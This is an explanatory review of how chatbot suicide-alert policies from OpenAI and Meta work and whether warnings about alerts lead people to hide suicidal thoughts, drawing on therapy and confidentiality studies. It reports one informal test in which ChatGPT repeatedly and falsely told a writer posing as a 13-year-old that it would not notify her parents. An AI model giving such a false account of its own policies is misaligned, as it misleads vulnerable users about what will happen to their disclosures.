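# Hiding suicidal thoughts from chatbots that may alert parents or staff

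## What happens when someone tells a chatbot they are suicidal, and what are users told about it?

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI for homework and office work, and some also tell the chatbot that they want to die. For years the usual response was a helpline number. Since September 2025, two of the largest providers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), have also introduced alerts. Their staff may read such a conversation, and the company may then message a parent or, in OpenAI's case, a person the user has named.

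Alerts to parents or staff are meant to bring help sooner, but people who know a chatbot can send them may hide suicidal thoughts from it. No experiment appears to have tested this directly on chatbot users. The closest evidence comes from recent studies of people who confide in chatbots, and from studies of patients, adolescents and soldiers who were told beforehand about the limits of confidentiality, meaning the conditions under which a professional will pass on what a client has said.

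Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan or intent. Self-harm is a wider category, since many people injure themselves with no wish to die. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat the two as distinct but discuss them together because they often occur in the same person and AI systems have trouble distinguishing intent. Disclosure means telling a person or system about one's suicidal thoughts, and concealment means deliberately denying, understating or omitting them. Escalation is any step that takes a disclosure beyond the conversation, to a reviewer, clinician, relative or emergency service. Notice is what users or patients learn beforehand about when and to whom a disclosure will go.

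OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that OpenAI gave the BBC a consistent figure of "more than a million". The estimate is based on what people typed, so it leaves out anyone who hid such thoughts from ChatGPT.

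McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had at some time asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A year earlier, using slightly different wording, the team had found 13.1%. Of those who had asked for such advice, 63.3% had told nobody that they did so, and only 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult. The survey did not cover suicide, and young people who don't mention their chatbot use may still talk to adults about their distress. Those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to use a chatbot for it. Still, some of these young people may be telling chatbots things that they tell no adult.

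### One disclosure, step by step

A 15-year-old who has linked her ChatGPT account to her father's might write that she no longer wants to be alive.

Detecting suicidal thoughts depends on a classifier, a program that sorts messages or conversations by whether they show signs of risk. Companies publish little about how their classifiers work. How much text the program considers at once matters a good deal. It can judge a single message, a whole conversation, several conversations or an account's history. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, all the large providers they examined have filters that react to words or phrases in a single message, but long conversations remain a known weak point, and OpenAI has found that its safeguards degrade as a conversation goes on. Suicidal thoughts are easier to detect when a user states them outright than when they show gradually over several weeks.

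If the classifier detects a risk, the chatbot may go into crisis mode, which means it changes its own behaviour, for example by showing helplines, switching to a different model or restricting topics. An OpenAI help article describes small messages headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in". Providers differ in how much conversation they allow after that. Saltz and Leibowicz report that, as of February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect a prompt with a high probability of self-harm or suicide to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, whereas ChatGPT kept talking and offered calming exercises alongside the hotline. They doubt that ending the conversation and showing a number is adequate support by clinical standards. Crisis mode is not escalation, because it doesn't alert anyone outside the conversation, but the user may not see the difference.

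In human review, staff read a flagged conversation and decide whether to act. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the announcement that launched the company's alerts, describes "a small team of specially trained people" who examine what its systems have flagged. Meta's staff check every flagged chat before an alert goes out. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) links this manual check to the period while the company is still improving its detection, so it is unclear whether staff will keep reading every case.

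The 15-year-old's father would then get a parental alert, a message sent by email, text or push notification saying that a teenager's conversation suggested a risk of self-harm. For adults, OpenAI began rolling out a feature in May 2026 that can alert a trusted contact, someone the user has chosen in advance to be told in a crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of under one hour for the human review.

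The last possible step is to call emergency services, but companies have announced more than they have put into operation. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might refer threats against other people to law enforcement but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. A month later it said it was "working on the right process" for reaching emergency services, for instance when a teenager's life is in imminent danger and no parent answers. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed suicide cases to law enforcement as of February 2026. In July 2026 Meta wrote that it was building the ability to contact emergency services about conversations with Meta AI, for both adults and teenagers. It already does so for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and counted over 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the previous year. OpenAI's current help pages leave it to the user, the parent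 or the trusted contact to call emergency services.

By late October 2026, the steps in use were detection, crisis mode, human review and a message to one known person. According to the companies, sending police to a user's door because of a chat about suicide was still only planned.

### Who receives an alert, and on what grounds

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) presents the company's new controls in the context of that lawsuit. Engadget reports that, according to the complaint, Raine had talked to ChatGPT about four previous attempts. If this is true, he disclosed repeatedly to a system that could not alert his parents at the time. OpenAI launched its parental controls, including alerts, at the end of September.

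OpenAI's rules have since become more detailed. Its help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, covers teenagers, and *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* covers adults. Meta launched its alerts in July 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and planned to extend them to the rest of the world by the end of the year. Citing press reports, Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI* that a Meta alert does not include the teenager's exact message.

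| Feature | Who receives the alert | Stated threshold | What the alert contains | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: parental alert | A parent or guardian with a linked account | Reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern | The type of concern and sources of support; no transcript | The parent can opt out; either side can unlink, and the parent hears of it if the teenager does |
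| OpenAI: Trusted Contact | One adult whom the user chose and who accepted | Reviewers find that the conversation may indicate a serious safety situation | The user's name, the fact that suicide came up in a worrying way, and advice; no transcript | The user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time |
| Meta: parental alert | A parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools | A clear reference to hurting oneself, even a subtle one; in doubt, Meta alerts | A notification with expert advice on how to raise the subject | The announcement names no way to switch it off |

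None of these thresholds is precise enough for a user to predict whether a given sentence will trigger an alert. OpenAI's wording in 2025 was "signs of acute distress", and its current wording still reserves the alert for serious concerns, whereas Meta tells parents that it will sometimes alert them when there is no real cause for worry. Both companies accept some false alarms, which they could hardly avoid. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Most alerts will therefore concern people who would have survived anyway, though many of them will be in real distress.

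Teenagers can stop OpenAI's alerts by unlinking their account, but their parent receives a message that they have done so. Axios correctly reported that teenagers can turn the controls off, but it left out the message to the parent, which would make many of them hesitate.

Since April 2026, Meta has also let supervising parents see the topics their teenager has raised with Meta AI. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a topic appears even when the chatbot declined to answer. The list covers the past seven days, and the teenager can see it too, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. Parents see these topics routinely, whether or not there is any sign of risk, and this may shape what a teenager expects from the service as much as the rarer suicide alert does.

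Other providers go no further than crisis mode, as far as their published policies show. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults and runs a classifier, listed by Saltz and Leibowicz as a "suicide and self-harm classifier", that triggers a banner with crisis resources. Their primer lists safety filters and parental controls for younger children at Google, but no alert to a relative. Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Before that, it had offered parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not the content of the chats.

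### Do the alerts arrive?

The fullest test comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a report by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. The report covers the version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds that OpenAI announced in August 2026, and includes two separate exercises on parental alerts.

In one of them, testers opened more than a dozen free accounts, gave a teenager's age and linked each account to a parent's before starting any conversation. They played four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who injured herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No account triggered an alert.

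In the other exercise, testers sent a long series of mental-health prompts from accounts with linked parents. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. Before the August launch, the testers sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which called for a crisis resource, and received two alerts. One arrived three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them at crisis level, and again received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Both arrived within an hour of the testing on those topics. The alerts did not give the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT sent no more while the testers continued with the same subjects.

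The headline figures in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) are less alarming than they sound. The 450 prompts came from a single account, 199 of them did not call for a crisis resource, and a sensible system would not alert a parent after every message. The dozen accounts that triggered no alerts are more troubling.

It is less clear why the new accounts triggered no alerts. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teenager writes, so a first disclosure, however explicit, could easily go unreported. OpenAI replied that an alert can go out only once two accounts have been linked for about three hours, and then added a similar warning to its help page. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that and some for less.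 They stood by their interpretation but gave no breakdown. The accounts that triggered no alerts were also on the free tier, while the account behind the two later alerts was a paid one. The suicide alert dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which seems at odds with the idea that an account needs weeks of worrying talk. Only about a quarter of the new accounts belonged to the suicidal character. The test shows that a teenager can talk explicitly about suicide on a new, linked account without her parents being told, but it does not establish why, and it gives little evidence of how often this happens on ordinary accounts.

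Crisis mode was also unreliable. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists had judged necessary. By comparison, in Common Sense Media's tests of mental-health apps built for teenagers, the same kind of explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

Users have to find and set up Trusted Contact before they need it. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that the set-up may be challenging for someone in crisis. The user has to open the settings, name an adult and supply an email address, and the feature starts only if that person accepts within the week OpenAI allows. There seem to be no tests of whether Trusted Contact messages or Meta's alerts arrive.

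### What users can find out, and when

OpenAI warns adults and teenagers quite differently. When the system flags a chat for human review and the user is an adult with a trusted contact, ChatGPT tells the user in the conversation that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to reach that person first. OpenAI promises that if the user has not seen this message, the conversation will not go to reviewers for this purpose and the contact will not be notified. The adult has also set up the arrangement, and has probably discussed it with the contact, as OpenAI recommends.

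The help page on parental controls explains who may receive an alert about a teenager and for what kind of concern. It does not mention any message in the chat to warn the teenager before reviewers read the conversation or a parent receives an alert. The screens shown to new teenage users do not clearly warn them either. Common Sense Media records five of these screens. The one on wellbeing says that ChatGPT "takes extra care with sensitive topics" and may suggest a break, but does not make clear whether extra care could include alerting a parent. Meta's July 2026 announcement is addressed to parents and does not say whether teenagers are told that an alert is possible or that one has been sent.

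A teenager might ask ChatGPT whether it would alert their parents. OpenAI's help page says teenagers can ask it about the controls on their account, so it should be able to answer accurately. There is little evidence of what it tells them. *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls*, published by BrightCanary, which sells a rival monitoring app, describes how one of the company's writers posed as a 13-year-old and asked whether ChatGPT would notify her parents. The chatbot repeatedly assured her that it would not, and came close to the real policy only after a lot of prodding from the writer, who had already read the policy. One undated, informal trial by a competitor can't show how often this happens. But the question deserves a proper test, because a false promise of secrecy would be worse than no answer. It might lead a teenager to reveal something they would otherwise have kept private, which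 their parents could then be told about.

The law requires only some of this to be public. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots, which it defines as those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Whether and how far this covers general assistants such as ChatGPT is debatable. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol on their websites and, from July 2027, report the number of these referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis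 services, and to remind users at intervals that they are not talking to a human.

Neither statute requires a company to alert a parent, or to warn users when they disclose suicidal thoughts that staff may read the conversation. A company could meet California's publication requirement with a page that few teenagers will open. Federal proposals lean towards more escalation. The CHAT Act, as Senator Jon Husted introduced it in September 2025, would require companies to tell a parent immediately about any interaction involving suicidal ideation on a minor's companion account. Such a rule would not allow a threshold of seriousness like OpenAI's.

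### Policy, notice and what people already believe

The escalation policy, the notice a user receives about it, and what the user believed before reading any notice could each change what a person types. Anyone asking whether alerts discourage people from disclosing suicidal thoughts has to distinguish among the three.

Teenagers who don't know that a chatbot may alert their parents won't hide suicidal thoughts for that reason, but they can change their behaviour after an alert if they work out how a parent found out. If alerts are as rare on ordinary accounts as they were in Common Sense Media's tests of new ones, few teenagers will have learned about the policy this way. They are more likely to have learned about it from news coverage, from friends or when linking their account with a parent's.

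OpenAI could show teenagers the in-chat message that adults with a trusted contact already see, without changing who is alerted or why. Any effect on disclosure would then come from the message alone. Timing also matters, because users who read about alerts during set-up may be well that day and may have forgotten six months later, while those who see a message during a crisis have already disclosed something and are deciding whether to say more.

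The user's prior belief is the easiest of the three factors to overlook. Some people assume that what they tell a chatbot stays private, so an honest notice could make them say less. Others expect worse consequences than the notice describes. Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises that some avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. Someone with the same fear about chatbots may already be holding back, and might say more on learning that the company contacts one chosen friend and does not call the police. Because the same notice could silence some users and reassure others, an average across both groups might show no effect.

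The distinction also affects what can be concluded from a study. An experiment that warns only one group measures the effect of the warning, given what participants already believed. A comparison of users before and after a company introduces alerts combines the effects of the policy, the notice and press coverage. Surveys of young chatbot users could at least establish what they believe beforehand, but McBain and colleagues asked only whom respondents had told about using a chatbot, not who they thought might be reading their conversations.

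## Why do patients hide suicidal thoughts from therapists?

Like chatbot users now, people in psychotherapy have long had to decide whether to disclose suicidal thoughts, knowing that therapists may break confidentiality or arrange a hospital admission when a client seems to be in danger. Several research teams have asked people who hid suicidal thoughts from a clinician why they did so. Fear of what would happen if they told came up in each study, but how often people gave that reason depended a good deal on how the researchers asked.

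Blanchard and Farber (2018), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, collected short written answers from 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts. Seventy per cent said they feared unwanted practical effects on their lives outside therapy. The main fear was involuntary hospitalisation, which clients expected even if they disclosed only mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were significant but secondary reasons.

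These answers come from a survey about dishonesty in therapy generally, described in Blanchard's Columbia University doctoral dissertation, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017). Between 2014 and 2016, the Columbia team advertised the survey on Craigslist, an American classified-advertising site, and 1,345 people who were in therapy or had been in the past year completed it. Of these, 107 had hidden suicidal thoughts or attempts from their therapist and agreed to explain why. The 66 clients in the later article appear to be those of the 107 who took the survey's second version, so the article and the dissertation should count as one study.

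Blanchard asked the 107 clients to explain in their own words what made it hard to be honest. Seventy-eight (73%) feared some practical consequence, and 56 (52%) mentioned involuntary hospitalisation. Clients mentioned other specific consequences much less often. Twelve did not want medication or a change of medication, nine feared that family, friends or colleagues would find out, and four feared for their career or studies. Clients often described these other consequences as results of a hospital stay. One feared that her child would go into foster care because she had nobody else to look after the child. Nine clients wanted to remain free to end their lives, though none described an immediate danger.

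### Shame, low priority and fear of consequences

Earlier research on secrets in therapy often found that shame was the main motive. In Blanchard's survey, 16% of clients mentioned embarrassment or shame when they wrote freely, but 62% of the 60 who later chose from a list of reasons selected it. In both formats, 73% cited practical consequences. Blanchard suggests that clients may have taken embarrassment for granted, or found it embarrassing to bring up. On the list, 44 people chose practical consequences and 37 chose embarrassment or shame, a difference too small to rank the two reasons with any confidence.

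For comparison, the same list of reasons went to 612 clients who had been dishonest about something other than suicide, such as infidelity, drug use or their feelings about the therapist. Clients could tick several reasons.

| Reason for not being honest | Hid suicidal thoughts (60 clients) | Hid something else (612 clients) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical consequences | 73% | 14% |
| Embarrassment or shame | 62% | 61% |
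| It would distract from other topics | 23% | 27% |
| Doubt that the therapist can help or understand | 22% | 24% |
| The therapist would be upset, hurt or disappointed | 18% | 16% |
| It would bring up overwhelming emotions | 18% | 18% |

Clients who hid suicidal thoughts were five times as likely to report fear of practical consequences as clients who hid other things. No other listed reason set them apart, including embarrassment, which was about equally common whatever clients hid.

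Some clients kept quiet because the subject seemed unimportant to them. Of the 107 clients, 22 thought they were unlikely ever to attempt suicide, and 18 wanted to control the direction of therapy, often to keep the time for other problems. About two-thirds of those who saw themselves as low-risk also mentioned fear of consequences such as hospitalisation. A client who is sure she would never act on her thoughts, but doubts her therapist would believe her, has a good reason to say nothing. Another 17 clients blamed the therapist, for example for never asking or for seeming more worried about legal liability than about the client.

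The fear also depends on who is listening. Blanchard contrasts his results with a 2012 study by Burton Denmark, Hess and Becker of college students who had seriously considered suicide and told nobody. Only 7% of the students' reasons concerned repercussions such as forced treatment or removal from school. The most common reason was that they thought they were at low risk. Blanchard thinks the results differ because the students had friends and family in mind as well as professionals, whereas his clients were thinking of someone who could have them committed.

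*Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent* provides similar evidence. In that study, 10.4% of patients disclosed to research assistants and 5.6% to clinicians. This may be because research assistants don't usually decide on a patient's treatment, although they may also have asked differently from clinicians. If the same holds for chatbots, users who know that a chatbot has started to alert parents or staff will see it less as a friend and more as a therapist.

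Patients may hide suicidal thoughts partly because they are talking to a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who reported suicidal ideation in an app denied it in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can fade within a day, which may explain some of the denials. But a human interviewer can both judge people and act on what they say, so shame could explain the result as well as fear of consequences could.

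Shame seems to be a common reason. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 survey of two online samples of Americans: 2,011 adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,499 people aged 50 or over on a commercial survey panel. Of those who had experienced suicidal thoughts, 37.8% in the first sample and 37.0% in the second had at some time avoided telling a doctor, nurse or other medical caregiver. More than 70% of those who gave reasons in each sample cited embarrassment. Many also did not want to be judged or lectured (66% and 53%), to face a difficult follow-up such as therapy or antidepressants (62% and 51%), or to have the information in their medical record (57% and 53%).

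But Levy and colleagues pooled the reasons for hiding suicidal thoughts with those for hiding depression, abuse and sexual assault. In Blanchard's survey, fear of consequences was much rarer for other secrets, so the pooled figures probably understate how often it leads patients to hide suicidal thoughts. Unwanted treatment and an entry in the medical record are also consequences, though milder than being held in a locked ward.

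Neither survey measured how serious people's suicidal thoughts were, but interviews suggest that some people at much higher risk share this fear. According to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018), Richards and colleagues approached 42 adults who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a health questionnaire and had probably attempted suicide within 60 days of completing it. Among the 26 who agreed to talk, fear of what would follow disclosure was one reason for having kept quiet. With so few interviews, the study can't establish how common this fear is before an attempt.

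### Young people who already see a clinician

*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a group closer in age to the teenagers affected by parental alerts. The 513 participants were Australians aged 16 to 25 who had experienced suicidal thoughts and had seen a mental health professional, both within the past year. They were recruited through Facebook advertisements in October 2020. Their median age was 17, and 84% were female. Of those who answered the question, 191 (39%) had not told the professional about their suicidal thoughts, and 80 had told nobody.

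The most common reason was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential. The 133 participants who ticked it equal about 70% of the 191 who had not disclosed, the group the question was meant for. The paper reports 25.9% because it divides by all 513 participants. As shares of the 191, about 42% said that other mental health problems interfered more with their lives, 42% expected the thoughts to pass, 39% expected the professional to judge them or respond badly, and 32% said that the professional had never asked.

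It is less clear who these young people wanted to keep from finding out. None of the listed reasons mentioned hospitals or parents, and a 17-year-old may well have been worried about a parent. Of the 20 participants who added their own suggestions about what would encourage them to disclose, seven wanted an assurance that they would not go to hospital.

Of the participants who ranked suicidal thoughts among the three most important problems to discuss, 74% had disclosed them, compared with 41% of the others. Participants who had attempted suicide were also more likely to have disclosed suicidal thoughts (77%) than those who had not (47%). After McGillivray and colleagues adjusted for other factors, both differences remained, but the severity of recent suicidal thoughts was not clearly linked to disclosure.

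Patients who had told their therapist about suicidal thoughts also rated the relationship higher, averaging 83 on a scale from 19 to 114, compared with 74 for those who had not. Trust may have made disclosure easier, or a good response to disclosure may have built trust. A single survey can't show which.

Participants who reported more stigma were more likely to have disclosed their suicidal thoughts, which is odd if shame is what keeps people silent. Most items on the stigma scale concern rejection by friends and family after they learn about suicidal thoughts, and McGillivray and colleagues suggest that such rejection led some young people to turn to professionals. A simpler explanation may be that people who tell more people have more chances of a bad reaction. Either way, the scale is a poor measure of the shame someone might feel before telling anyone.

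Two-thirds of the whole sample said they would be more likely to disclose suicidal thoughts if they knew the information would stay confidential, and 54% said they would be if the professional asked about such thoughts. Clinicians can always ask, even when they can't promise confidentiality.

### Whom people tell, and whether it helps

Many people who hide suicidal thoughts from professionals tell someone else. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,074 adults in five US states who had ever had suicidal thoughts. The participants came from a panel that aims to represent the general population, so they were less self-selected than people who answer an advertisement about therapy or suicide.

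About three-quarters (812) had told someone. Of these, 66% had told a partner, friend, parent or other relative, 35% a mental health professional and 5.5% a suicide prevention hotline. Only about 40% of the sample reported having used mental health services, so many people may never have had a professional to tell. The lower figure for professionals is therefore not good evidence that people fear them.

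Participants also rated how each person or service had responded, on a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 5 (very helpful). Mental health professionals averaged 4.01 and personal contacts 3.74, but among the 210 people who had told both, the difference could have been due to chance. Psychologists had the highest average, at 4.31, and parents the lowest, at 3.52. Ratings of parents also varied the most. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most sources were neither helpful nor harmful. That seems too pessimistic, because the averages are closer to 4 (somewhat helpful) than to 3 (neutral). However, only people who had disclosed gave ratings, and they may have chosen listeners they expected to respond well.

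Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than white participants to have told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People who had attempted suicide, had used mental health services or thought well of them were more likely to have told someone. General mistrust of other people made no clear difference, though the survey measured it with only three questions. People who generally trust others may still fear what a therapist would do.

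### How much of the fear is exaggerated?

Many clients in Blanchard's study believed that any mention of suicidal thoughts could put them in hospital. One who had never come close to an attempt told her therapist she had no such thoughts, because she was afraid of being committed. Nine of the 56 who feared hospitalisation considered themselves at low risk.

The reporting rules are usually narrower than these clients assumed. According to McGillivray and colleagues, psychologists in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom have no legal duty to report suicide risk unless there is an immediate and specific danger that only reporting can avert. A client with passing suicidal thoughts who expects to be put in a locked ward is therefore probably mistaken. The therapist could correct this by explaining the rules in language the client can easily understand, as Blanchard and Farber recommend.

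But nobody measured how wrong the clients were. Blanchard inferred the exaggeration from their written answers, and did not ask how likely they thought hospitalisation was or check what their therapists would have done. He allows that some may have judged an anxious therapist correctly. Others had been in hospital before, and several described the experience as traumatic. One client said her therapist had called emergency services after an earlier disclosure. Explaining the rules would do little to reassure people whose fears come from experience.

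The rules are also hard to apply. McGillivray and colleagues note that many clinicians are confused about when to break confidentiality, so clients can hardly be expected to predict when they will. One of Blanchard's clients had learned that she could discuss suicide as long as she was not at "immediate risk", but she didn't know whether "immediate" meant within a week, a month or a year.

Even a client who understands the risks of disclosure accurately might stay silent. A small chance of losing a job or custody of a child can outweigh the benefit of disclosing if that benefit seems small. Of the 60 clients who answered a question about how concealment had affected their therapy, 65% said it had made no difference and 28% thought it had hurt their progress. Fifty-five percent of clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts said they would probably never be more honest about them with anyone,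 compared with 33% of clients who had hidden something else.

General education about suicide may not remove the fear of hospitalisation either. Blanchard cites a 2008 study of 854 high-school students in Colorado. After a suicide education programme, 48% said this fear would probably stop them from seeking help if they became suicidal. They were predicting their behaviour in a hypothetical crisis, and the programme may not have covered when hospitals admit people.

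### What clients said would make them more honest

Blanchard also asked how a therapist could make it easier to be honest about suicidal thoughts, and 64 clients answered. Half of them (32) wanted some assurance about reporting. (The dissertation gives this as 45%, which doesn't match its count.) Twenty of the 32 wanted a promise that the therapist would not report them, eight wanted to know in advance what would trigger a report, and four wanted a say in the decision.

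Ten of the 64 clients wanted the therapist to ask direct questions, six wanted to hear that their thoughts were normal or their feelings valid, and five wanted a closer relationship. Thirteen said that nothing the therapist did would help. Blanchard and Farber write that nearly half of the clients would be more honest "only if" the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The answers don't support "only if", because clients were naming things that would help and could name more than one.

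Most of those who wanted an assurance were asking for a different rule. Only eight of the 64 asked for what an accurate notice can provide. Twenty wanted a promise, which an honest therapist could not make without exceptions. An explanation might still help more than those eight, since some of the twenty may have wanted a promise because they overestimated how often therapists report. A therapist might reassure them, without promising anything, by explaining that passing suicidal thoughts rarely lead to hospitalization.

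Clear rules could also help people decide what to leave out. One client wanted to know the protocol before deciding how much to share. Another discussed suicide with her therapist in abstract terms but hid the extent of her plans because she knew they would trigger a report. Explaining the rules accurately might therefore lead more people to disclose mild thoughts and fewer to disclose serious plans, and a simple count of disclosures would not show that decrease.

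These surveys all rely on people's own accounts of why they stayed silent, sometimes years later. A client who says they feared hospitalisation might have stayed silent out of shame even if hospitalisation had been impossible. None of the surveys compared people who had heard the rules beforehand with people who had not. Blanchard's clients believed that knowing the rules would make them more honest, but he left testing this to future research. Such a test requires experiments that vary what people are told.

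## Does telling people the limits of confidentiality reduce what they disclose?

Most existing studies suggest that people report fewer suicidal thoughts when they expect consequences, but a randomised trial that measured adolescents' actual answers found no decrease on average. These studies only approximate the ideal experiment, in which researchers would tell a random half of a group that somebody will act on any mention of suicidal thoughts, tell the other half that nobody will, and then ask everyone the same questions. This is hard to justify because it means promising to do nothing for people who may be in danger.

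### A warning added halfway through a trial

Howard, Lothen-Kline and Boekeloo (2004), in *Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students*, describe a trial that followed adolescents over time to test a programme for preventing alcohol use and HIV infection. One question was about suicidal thoughts. While still enrolling participants, the researchers noticed that a small but significant number had answered yes. The trial's ethics boards decided that the researchers had to break confidentiality.

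The researchers then revised the consent form to state explicitly that they would break confidentiality if a participant reported suicidal ideation. After this change, significantly fewer adolescents reported it. *Truth and consequences* (Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues, 2003) had already discussed confidentiality and disclosure in this kind of research, apparently based on the same trial, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

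This study's warning was the most similar to a notice about chatbot alerts, because young people learned beforehand that a yes would involve people other than those asking. But the trial randomly assigned adolescents only to a prevention programme, so the effect of the consent form has to be judged by comparing answers from before and after it changed. Other things may have changed at the same time. The boards stepped in because of the number of yes answers, and if that number was unusually high by chance, it would probably have fallen anyway. Staff who had just had to break confidentiality may also have introduced the question differently. Statistical significance also doesn't show how large the decrease was.

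Some of the missing reports may not have been concealed suicidal thoughts. A teenager filling in a long questionnaire might tick yes because of a dark mood months ago, but answer more carefully when the answer has consequences. Neither the trial nor the other studies in this section had an independent way to establish who was suicidal.

The new form set no threshold for how serious suicidal thoughts had to be before confidentiality was broken, so an adolescent with a passing thought faced the same breach as one with a plan, and had less to gain from it. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which reserves alerts for serious concerns, people with passing thoughts would have less reason to hide them, as long as they know the rule and believe it.

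With an anonymous survey, the researchers would have avoided this dilemma, but they would have found it hard to follow the same adolescents over time and could not have helped those who answered yes.

### A randomised trial in an emergency department

Random assignment avoids most of the problems of a before-and-after comparison. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions*, a systematic review, includes a 2012 trial by King and colleagues that tested whether adolescents answer a suicide screen differently when they expect to talk to someone afterwards. The researchers recruited 245 patients aged 13 to 17 seeking emergency medical care. They told 112 of them that a staff member would follow up in person and 133 that there would be no in-person follow-up. The researchers expected the adolescents awaiting a follow-up to report less.

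On average, adolescents who expected the follow-up did not report less suicidal ideation. The review gives a difference of 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.38), where a positive number appears to mean that they reported more. The trial is therefore compatible with no effect or a modest increase, and it makes an average decrease of more than about an eighth of a standard deviation unlikely.

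However, the effect depended on whether the family received public assistance. Among adolescents whose families did not, those who expected a follow-up reported significantly more suicidal thoughts. Among those whose families did, expecting one led to fewer reports of aggressive and delinquent behaviour. Some teenagers may have seen the follow-up as an offer of help, while others, with more reason to be wary of officials, may have seen it as a risk. But the researchers looked at several kinds of answer in several subgroups, so these differences could be due to chance.

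The trial is also weaker evidence about alerts than its design might suggest. Everyone in the group seems to have had the 20-minute follow-up session whatever they answered, so a teenager could not avoid it by denying suicidal thoughts. A parental alert, however, goes out only if the teenager discloses something, which gives a teenager who dreads the alert a reason to say nothing.

### Two questionnaires for the same soldiers

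For *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) gave 789 members of the US National Guard, a largely part-time military force, two questionnaires about current suicidal thoughts. One was part of a risk assessment, and the soldiers knew their answers could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health professionals, which they could avoid by not disclosing suicidal thoughts. They also knew those professionals would not see their answers to the other questionnaire.

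On the questionnaire that could lead to a referral, 6.0% of soldiers reported suicidal thoughts, about 36% fewer than the 9.4% who did so on the private one. *Preventing Suicide in the National Guard*, a summary by the Military Suicide Research Consortium, describes the same result as soldiers being 60% more likely to report suicidal thoughts in private.

In this study, 61.5% of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the private questionnaire denied them on the one that could lead to a referral. Of those who reported them on the referral questionnaire, 39.0% denied them on the private one. These are shares of two different groups, the first of which is larger, so it is a coincidence that they add up to about 100.

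The published percentages imply that, of every 1,000 soldiers, about 58 reported suicidal thoughts only on the private questionnaire, 23 only on the referral questionnaire and 36 on both. About seven in ten of the soldiers whose answers differed reported suicidal thoughts only on the private questionnaire.

Fear of referral can't explain the answers of the 23. Some may have misread a question or changed their minds, and others may have wanted help and reported their thoughts where somebody would act on them. If mistakes were as common in the other direction, some of the 58 were not hiding anything either. The difference between the two groups, about 35 soldiers in 1,000, is a better estimate of how many hid suicidal thoughts because they might be referred.

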